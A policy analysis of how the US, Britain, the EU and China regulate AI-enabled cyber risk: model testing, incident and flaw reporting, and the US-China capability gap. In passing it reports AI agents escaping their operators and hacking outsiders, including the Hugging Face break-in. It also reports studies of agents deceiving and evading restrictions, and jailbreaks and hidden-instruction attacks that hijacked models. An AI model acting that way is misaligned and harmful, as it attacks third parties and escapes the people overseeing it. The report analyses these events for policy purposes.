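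Recent amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left these duties in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, will now start in December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products in August 2028. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

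The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

On 29 August, the AI Office used its powers for the first time by sending developers formal requests for information. Some concerned model security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can carry out its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

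#### Has the EU had access to the strongest models?

In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had offered access in late May, but negotiating the terms took months, and the American export controls in June complicated the talks. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not share with the agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

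ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act. Its access came from negotiation, not a legal order. The access helps European defenders, but it is not an inspection by the AI Office. Up to then, the AI Office's publicly reported steps were written requests.

Britain tested the original Mythos months before ENISA got any version, which gives Reynolds's argument some support. But the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers when those talks began, so the delay is weak evidence of what the powers can achieve. Neither Britain nor the EU got Mythos 5.1 at first, although only the EU had a compulsory regime. American policy seems to have mattered more in that case than European or British law.

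### China tests services offered to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, can refuse to register a service, so registration works much more like a licence than anything in the United States, Britain or the EU.

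The technical standard for these assessments, TC260-003, requires a company to have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or trade secrets. A model could do well on this test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The Measures also exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a powerful agent that a developer uses only internally. The American review has the same gap.

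China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI can make attacks easier by finding flaws, cracking passwords and writing malicious code. It recommends that developers and service providers share information about flaws, threats and incidents. A second edition, published in September 2025, gave more attention to loss of control over AI. Both editions are guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

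China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It adds an article on AI that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and better risk monitoring and supervision. The article does not set a test of cyber ability or a threshold for dangerous models. The amendments also raised the fines for operators that neglect their security, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if critical infrastructure loses its main functions.

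### How fast victims have to report an attack

Britain's current rules date from 2018. Operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, have 72 hours to tell their regulator about an incident that seriously disrupts the service, as Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains. They may not have to report an attacker who steals data or hides in a network for months without disrupting the service.

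The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would shorten the deadline for reporting incidents and widen the duty to report them. An organisation would have to send a brief notice within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. The duty would also apply to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and would cover attacks that threaten a system's security but haven't yet disrupted it. Fines for serious breaches would reach £17 million or 4 percent of turnover.

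The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and sent the bill back to the Lords, who were due to debate it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm Travers Smith, notes that many of the bill's changes need further regulations before they take effect.

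The new rules may also leave out the government. In late November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. While investigations were still under way, the prime minister said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, according to 10 Downing Street. In response, ministers promised to review whether the rules should cover government services.

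The EU already has the two-stage reporting system that Britain is planning. Its NIS2 Directive requires essential and important organisations in 18 sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. But the directive works through national laws, which member states had until October 2024 to pass. In May 2025 the Commission was still pressing 19 of them to finish.

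China's deadlines are much shorter. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident to the police and the authority responsible for their sector. Most other organisations have four hours. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. The organisation must submit a final report within 30 days after it has dealt with the incident.

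Suppose a power company discovers a serious attack at 9 a.m. on Monday. In China, it has to report by 10 a.m. In the EU, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. In Britain, the company currently has until Thursday to report, but under the bill it would have the same deadlines as in the EU.

An operator can report within an hour that something is wrong, but can seldom find out what happened that quickly. China's rules therefore let operators send the basic facts first and add the rest later. Such early reports can help officials spot several attacks that begin at once, but they also take up the time of staff who are trying to stop the attack. A deadline does not guarantee a prompt report either, as Services Australia's late reports of data leaks show.

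### What developers have to report about their own agents

All those rules put the duty on the organisation under attack. The AI Act also places one on the developer, who has to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
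- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

This is broader than California's law, which covers few break-ins unless somebody is hurt. If the five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and the victim would still have depended on someone to pass it on.

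Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that summer's hacking incidents before the public heard of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The approaching deadline may have encouraged the companies to do this, but they may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a major regulator.

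A single incident can fall under several European laws. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists five that may apply to AI agents, depending on what the agent does, where it runs and who uses it. A bank whose agent leaks customer data might have to work out its duties under the AI Act, NIS2, data protection law and the EU's rules for financial firms while dealing with the leak.

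Britain started to consider developers only on 12 October 2026, when the government promised to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers".

A week later, the government proposed a new clause for the cybersecurity bill that would let officials gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and further regulations would settle the details.

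Critics disagree about whether the clause is too strong or too weak, and both readings are possible until the regulations exist. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that it doesn't cover near misses or agents that nobody was overseeing in the first place. His company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in broader rules. But he also reports that when a minister was asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply by letter.

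The British government rejected a more drastic amendment by Lord Clement-Jones, which would have created a "kill switch" for AI. It argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

### Who hears about an unpatched flaw?

China and the EU both require companies to report some software flaws to the authorities, whereas the United States and Britain mostly rely on voluntary reports. The Chinese and European rules differ in which flaws they cover.

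China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and likely harm. The duty applies whether or not a patch exists or anyone has exploited the flaw. The ministry passes the reports to the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre.

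The rule also generally stops researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a patch, and it bars them from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who uses AI to find a flaw in an American program can therefore tell the program's maker, but probably not an American clearinghouse such as GOLD EAGLE.

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered the Log4j flaw and reported it to the software's maintainers. This was the normal international procedure, and millions of users benefited from the report. China's industry ministry then suspended the company from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the government quickly enough.

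#### Do reported flaws help state hackers?

Critics say that the rule gives China's intelligence services a supply of flaws that nobody can yet defend against. The best evidence is where the reports go. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced them from the ministry to CNCERT/CC and on to its partners. These included an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service behind many Chinese hacking operations.

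Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that Chinese state groups used more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year, and gave the rule as a likely reason. This is weaker evidence, because better detection or more ambitious hackers could also explain the increase. In 2025, Microsoft stopped giving early exploit code to some companies whose countries require them to report flaws to the government. The decision shows that Microsoft took the risk seriously, but does not prove that anyone had misused a report.

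Older research is consistent with this. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that a national vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security published the most dangerous flaws later than others. The company suspected that the ministry was first checking whether its hackers could use them. This research predates the reporting rule by four years, so it shows what the ministry might want to do with flaws, but not what it did with those reported under the rule.

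None of this evidence shows that a particular flaw reported by a company was later used in a state attack. Intelligence services would hide such a link, so the lack of evidence does not rule it out. Reports can reach the Ministry of State Security by a known route, which makes misuse easy, and a company that has to report an unpatched flaw cannot control how the information is then used.

The Chinese rule also obliges makers to fix flaws promptly and warn their users. Western agencies keep some flaws for their own operations too. The United States and Britain have both published how officials decide whether to disclose a flaw the government has found or keep it for spying. But those procedures do not oblige companies to tell the government about every flaw they discover in their products.

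The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. From 11 September 2026, it requires makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already using. They must send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Most of the Act's other duties, including rules on secure design, start in December 2027.

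In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 50 security experts objected that this would create a store of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or European agencies could misuse. The final text lets national teams delay sharing especially sensitive reports. The danger is also smaller than in China, because at least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw and defenders need to know about it too. But the same concern applies to GOLD EAGLE, and AI will increase the number of flaws in all such stores.

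### What operators get in return

NIS2 requires national response teams to reply to an operator's early warning within 24 hours where possible, and to give advice on request. How well this works depends on staffing, which varies between the 27 member countries. The United States has no equivalent requirement for CISA to reply to a hospital that reports an attack.

Britain's NCSC runs a free early warning service that tells organisations about threats to their networks. In November 2026, after seeing widespread flaws in refrigeration systems, it alerted companies in real time to attacks on those systems. Some meat suppliers' fridges still warmed up overnight. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, blamed years of neglected upgrades across the economy and said Britain had built itself "on tech on the cheap".

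The British bill would also require IT companies and data centres to identify customers likely to have been affected by an incident and keep them informed. At present, these companies have no duty to tell customers about incidents, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*. Criminals could imitate these notices, since fake and genuine ones both tend to ask people to check an account or change a password. Exclaimer, a company that sells email tools, therefore advises organisations to agree in advance on a way to verify notices.

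In China, makers must tell their users about flaws and how to fix them. CNCERT/CC and the national databases also publish warnings, but Recorded Future's findings give operators a reason not to rely on Chinese databases alone for the most serious flaws.

AISI and the NCSC are working together on how to respond when an autonomous AI agent causes an incident, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Two government pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems by October. That figure is more informative than GOLD EAGLE's published record because it counts repairs, though it covers only the government's own systems.

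#### Forecasts and the Five Eyes warning

The NCSC also publishes forecasts to help organisations plan. In May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with nobody directing the attack, so such attacks probably arrived earlier than the NCSC expected. The NCSC now says that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

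On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned business leaders that they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. Their statement, published as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for an attack. It also urges companies to use AI in their own defence.

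The agencies admitted that these actions "are not new". Piracy Monitor's *“Five Eyes” security agencies want closer scrutiny to AI* observed that officials and security suppliers had given similar warnings for years. In April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models were starting to do work that once needed rare expertise. At that time, the security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims about Claude Mythos risked exaggerating the immediate threat, because earlier AI tools had prompted similar alarms. The Record reported that he still thought organisations should reassess their defences.

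The joint statement contained no new evidence and did not promise operators any more information or help. It did contribute a timetable, which later events supported. Within six months, models had broken into real organisations and beaten AISI's hardest range. The statement's advice was old but could still be useful, because most organisations had not followed it. But the June warning came with no money for small water companies that could not afford to replace their equipment.

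### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to sign the compact at their summit that November. He named four aims:

1. People can control AI systems, notice when something goes wrong, and step in.
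2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims would address the gaps exposed by the Medicare breach and the dispute over AISI's access, but Britain has not made either compulsory at home. Reynolds's fear of losing access explains why an international agreement appeals to ministers. If every large economy had the same rule, a developer could not avoid it by leaving Britain.

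Getting that agreement will be difficult. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit, so AISI was due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Such standards could be useful without a signed compact, since governments that test the same model could at least compare their results.

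### The four systems compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | CAISSI by agreement; NSA-led review under Order 14409 | AISI, by agreement | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Companies, before registering public services |
| Is testing compulsory? | No, but officials have used export controls against a developer | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, for many public services, mainly on content |
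| Victims' deadline for serious attacks | 72 hours for critical infrastructure, once CISA's rule is in force | 72 hours; 24 and 72 hours under the bill | 24 and 72 hours, then a final report | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |
| Developers' duty when their AI causes a breach | No specific federal duty; California's law covers the gravest cases | None specific; the bill would let officials gather information | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | No separate duty in the 2025 incident rules |
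| Reporting flaws to the state | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Within 24 hours if attackers are using the flaw | Within two days, even if nobody has used it |
| What operators receive | CISA alerts, ISAC warnings and GOLD EAGLE findings | NCSC alerts and free early warnings | Reply from a national team within 24 hours where possible | Warnings from makers, CNCERT/CC and national databases |
| What the government publishes | Some past test results; the cyber threshold and review framework are secret | Many of AISI's methods and results | Rules and code; developers' full safety reports go to the AI Office | Rules and lists of registered services, without test scores |

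## How do these policies present AI competition as a security matter?

American officials often treat leading in AI and being safe from it as one goal. The title of the July 2025 Action Plan begins "Winning the Race". In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's first evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In Executive Order 14409, Trump promised a cybersecurity effort to enhance both national security and "our global AI dominance", and refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In June 2026, Representative Andrew Garbarino said that China was "months, if not now weeks, away" from frontier AI comparable to America's, according to The Cipher Brief.

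Chinese leaders prefer to talk about openness. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in AI. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, cautions that this slogan dates from 2017 and covers more than open-weight models. Openness also helps China compete, since developers around the world have quickly adopted its free models.

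American officials seldom set out their whole argument, but their statements and decisions suggest this reasoning:

1. Rivals will soon have AI models that are as good at hacking as America's.
2. Until then, America's lead gives defenders time to repair their systems.
3. Compulsory government review would slow American developers and cost the country its lead.
4. Review should therefore stay voluntary.

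David Sacks reportedly pressed the third point on Trump before the abandoned signing in May.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI evaluates Chinese models because the Action Plan requires it to. For its first report, it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap between the two groups was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

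In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older, while DeepSeek's own tests put it level with American models only two months older. CAISI's set included benchmarks DeepSeek had not reported on, two of them unpublished, which makes CAISI's estimate harder to inflate by training on the answers.

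The next model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, came out in June. CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on exploit development, compared with 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. It solved 39 percent of the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company was due to release the weights. They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports exploit scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models ran their own code in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average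 and the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST.

Kimi K3 finished that network in one of its ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who let it try ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The test did not penalise setting off alarms, which the nine failed attempts might have done on a real network.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports NIST's estimate that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, found a longer lag using its own index of cyber benchmarks. The table compares the estimates. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September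 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed.

| Model | Tester | What the tester measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber ability | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
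| GLM-5.3 | NIST, cited by The Straits Times | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gives less weight to its estimate for simulated networks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. All the estimates cover only released models. A Chinese company or agency could have a stronger model that it hasn't shown anyone, and American developers certainly have stronger unreleased models.

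#### Following is different from catching up

A four-month lag means that Chinese models can do now what American models could do four months ago. Chinese models won't necessarily catch up in the next four months, because American developers are improving their models too. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind about a third as long. Garbarino's "weeks" does not match any of the estimates in the table.

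The older abilities may still be enough to do serious harm. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In their tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks later, around the end of August. So a rival soon reached the level that had alarmed Washington in the spring, though by then the best American models were better.

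The gap can also close quickly. Z.ai says on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Its scores for exploiting flaws more than doubled within about two months, and Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

Whether China could overtake the United States depends partly on how its developers have kept up. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. A developer that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leading developers but needs their models' outputs to train on. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who now works for OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's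 performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was also doubtful, according to Lawfare. If they are right, Chinese developers could one day take the lead.

#### The gap that an attacker sees

These scores compare the models at full strength, but a criminal has to get past the American models' filters. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the security company Irregular. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards altogether. The weaker Chinese model may therefore already be more useful to many attackers.

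The gap is also smaller for some kinds of work. In November, the Israeli company A Security had seven models search specially built websites for planted flaws. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 found 93 percent and 86 percent of them in every run, matching or beating five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company did not test any Anthropic models, and several of the American models were not their makers' strongest. But finding flaws in websites is a large part of what ordinary criminals do, and the American models tested had no lead at it.

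### What defenders can do in four months

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw on the first day of a four-month lead. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws in Anthropic's open-source project, and organisations take a median of 43 days to install a patch. At those speeds, a typical organisation would have the patch installed after 57 days, with more than two months left. If maintainers needed the full 90 days that finders usually allow them, it would take 133 days, longer than the lead. Half of organisations would take longer still, and flaws found later in the period would leave less time.

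In the 20 weeks between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, Project Glasswing found thousands of serious flaws, faster than open-source maintainers could patch them. A longer lead would help those maintainers, but paying more of them would also help.

Four months is long enough to repair and update ordinary software, rehearse for an attack and take unneeded systems off the internet, but too short to replace a power station's control equipment or a bank's cryptography.

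A lead over China also gives no protection from attackers who don't use Chinese models. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several groups of researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an American model, to find two critical flaws in PHP. Dan Lorenc's company, Chainguard, heard that something was wrong with PHP and found one of the flaws the same night by asking a frontier model to look for serious vulnerabilities. Amazon reported that attackers were exploiting PHP by 17 October, four days before the flaws became public. Nobody has said what those attackers used, but they did not have to wait for Chinese models to match American ones.

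Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks the United States wastes its lead when it restricts its own models. Saxe (2026) points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers, control the software and can check it before release. Attackers avoid closed models because the developers watch for abuse and block them. He wants strong closed models to be widely available, with monitoring. If he is right, everyone else loses most of the time during which only about 100 or 200 organisations can use a model. The counterargument is that monitoring has to work from the first day, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it doubted that it would.

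It is too early to tell how much harm the open release of GLM-5.3 has done. According to Blanco, Lambert found no serious attack publicly tied to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Three weeks later, after the PHP flaws and other critical disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. The earlier lack of cases is weak evidence because an open-weight model runs on the attacker's own computers, so its developer has no records that could link it to a crime.

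### Would compulsory review cost the lead?

A 30-day government review is a quarter of a four-month lead, and the 90 days in the first draft of Trump's order would have been three-quarters. Because the government's 30 days come before other trusted partners get the model, the review also takes time from the banks and software makers that are supposed to benefit from the lead.

How much the country would lose depends on how its rivals keep up. If they rely on distillation, they cannot start until they can use the new American model, so a later release delays them too. If they make progress on their own, each day of review shortens the American lead. In both cases, the developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one. Anthropic voluntarily withheld models of Mythos's class from the public for nine weeks in spring 2026, and American models were still well ahead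 in the tests that July.

A more basic weakness in the argument is that a compulsory 30-day review takes no longer than a voluntary one. The developers with the strongest models already take part, so making the review compulsory would add delay only for those that now decline, or if officials could refuse a release or had too few testers to finish on time. Voluntary review also didn't prevent delay in June, when export controls cut defenders off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for two weeks or more.

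A short lead in AI is a good reason to keep reviews quick and predictable, but it doesn't show that they have to be optional. Supporters of voluntary review have good objections to a mandatory system. An official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for it, while hardly anyone will notice the repairs that a delay prevented, so officials who can block releases tend to conduct long reviews. CAISI's small budget would make a queue likely. An American rule would also not bind Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose models Americans could still download. These objections support having more testers and a deadline after which the developer can release its model, and a law could provide both.

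Someone who fears Chinese models could instead see their lag behind American ones as a reason to make testing mandatory. If any ability that appears in an American model will reach everyone without safeguards within months, the government needs to know early and with certainty what those abilities are. A voluntary scheme can't guarantee that, because a leading developer may stay out.

### Disputes over the evaluations

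#### Hacking, security and politics in one report

CAISI's first DeepSeek report covered very different kinds of risk, including how well the models could hack and how easily others could misuse or mislead them. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Its Kimi K2 Thinking report lists a score for agreement with party talking points beside the hacking scores. The model scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

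The political results are useful to a company that wants a model to summarise the news, and the Action Plan called for them, but they are irrelevant to whether a model can hack a hospital. When a minister sums up all the findings as proof that "American AI dominates", as Lutnick did, readers may suspect that the government chose the tests to reach that result. CAISI reports each result separately, so readers can ignore those they don't need. Its 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political scores.

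The security findings also become outdated quickly. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, which came out nine months after the first report, so it was no longer adequate to describe Chinese models simply as insecure. GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than the American models when CAISI searched for new attacks.

#### The choice of American models

How much cheaper Chinese models appear depends heavily on which American models they are compared with. CAISI found only one American model with similar scores and prices to V4 Pro's, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which did about as well on its cyber tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, about 45 times as much.

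Both comparisons are fair, but they suit different readers. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a business that wants the cheapest adequate model. AISI's comparison better shows how cheap an attack has become for someone who would otherwise need a leading American model. An official who cited only CAISI's figures could conclude that Chinese models have little price advantage.

Results also vary with the task and the set-up. Axios reported in June that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. CAISI, however, found it well behind at developing exploits. Even on the same exploit benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24.4 percent in the joint test with AISI later that month. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the 44-point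 gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is far too large to be explained by such variation.

#### Open-weight developers

The evaluations have contributed to a dispute about whether anyone should release strong open-weight models. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the administration who said the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. These companies lose customers to free models, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses them of using safety to hamper their competitors and argues that openness makes technology safer.

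The break-in at Hugging Face is the best example in favor of open-weight models. The company used them to help fend off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so a supplier cannot cut off defenders during an attack, but dangerous models also remain available.

An American ban on open models would stop American developers from releasing them, but Chinese ones would still be on the internet. Saxe thinks it would be very risky for American developers to abandon that market. American businesses that need open models would then depend even more on the countries Lutnick warned about. A ban on using Chinese models could protect some of those businesses from hidden flaws, but criminals would ignore it.

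Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August but holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' strongest models for hacking. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but Anthropic's researchers later got past the strengthened safeguards easily.

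### Does talk of a race do harm?

Critics of talk about an AI race can point to the order's shorter review period, which followed Trump's worries about America's lead over China. They can also cite CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, published in July and September after the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing on frontier models. Those reports include some American scores for comparison, but the public gets no full account of the risks of American models. A testing body that also has to show that its own country is winning is in an awkward position when an American company has the worst result.

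That is a practical problem, because the AI agents known to have escaped and attacked outsiders in 2026 were American. The Straits Times reported that Reuters found at least 20 studies documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents using Chinese models, but no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control. Chinese companies may disclose less, but the record does not support the idea that a model is safe because an American company made it.

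Talk of an AI race with China can also hinder preparation. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparation. These causes were mostly domestic, but a warning that China is weeks away makes it harder to settle such questions carefully.

The opposing argument is that losing the lead would be worse than any of this. The former intelligence official who wrote in The Cipher Brief argues that whoever first has these abilities and sets the terms for testing them will shape the rules others follow. GLM-5.3 supports this argument. Defenders had about 20 weeks with Mythos Preview before attackers could download something similar. If Z.ai had reached that level first and made the same choice about release, defenders would have had two weeks. The only good answer from critics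 of race talk is that a lead is useful only if the country that holds it uses testing, among other things, to find out what its models can do and fix the flaws they reveal.

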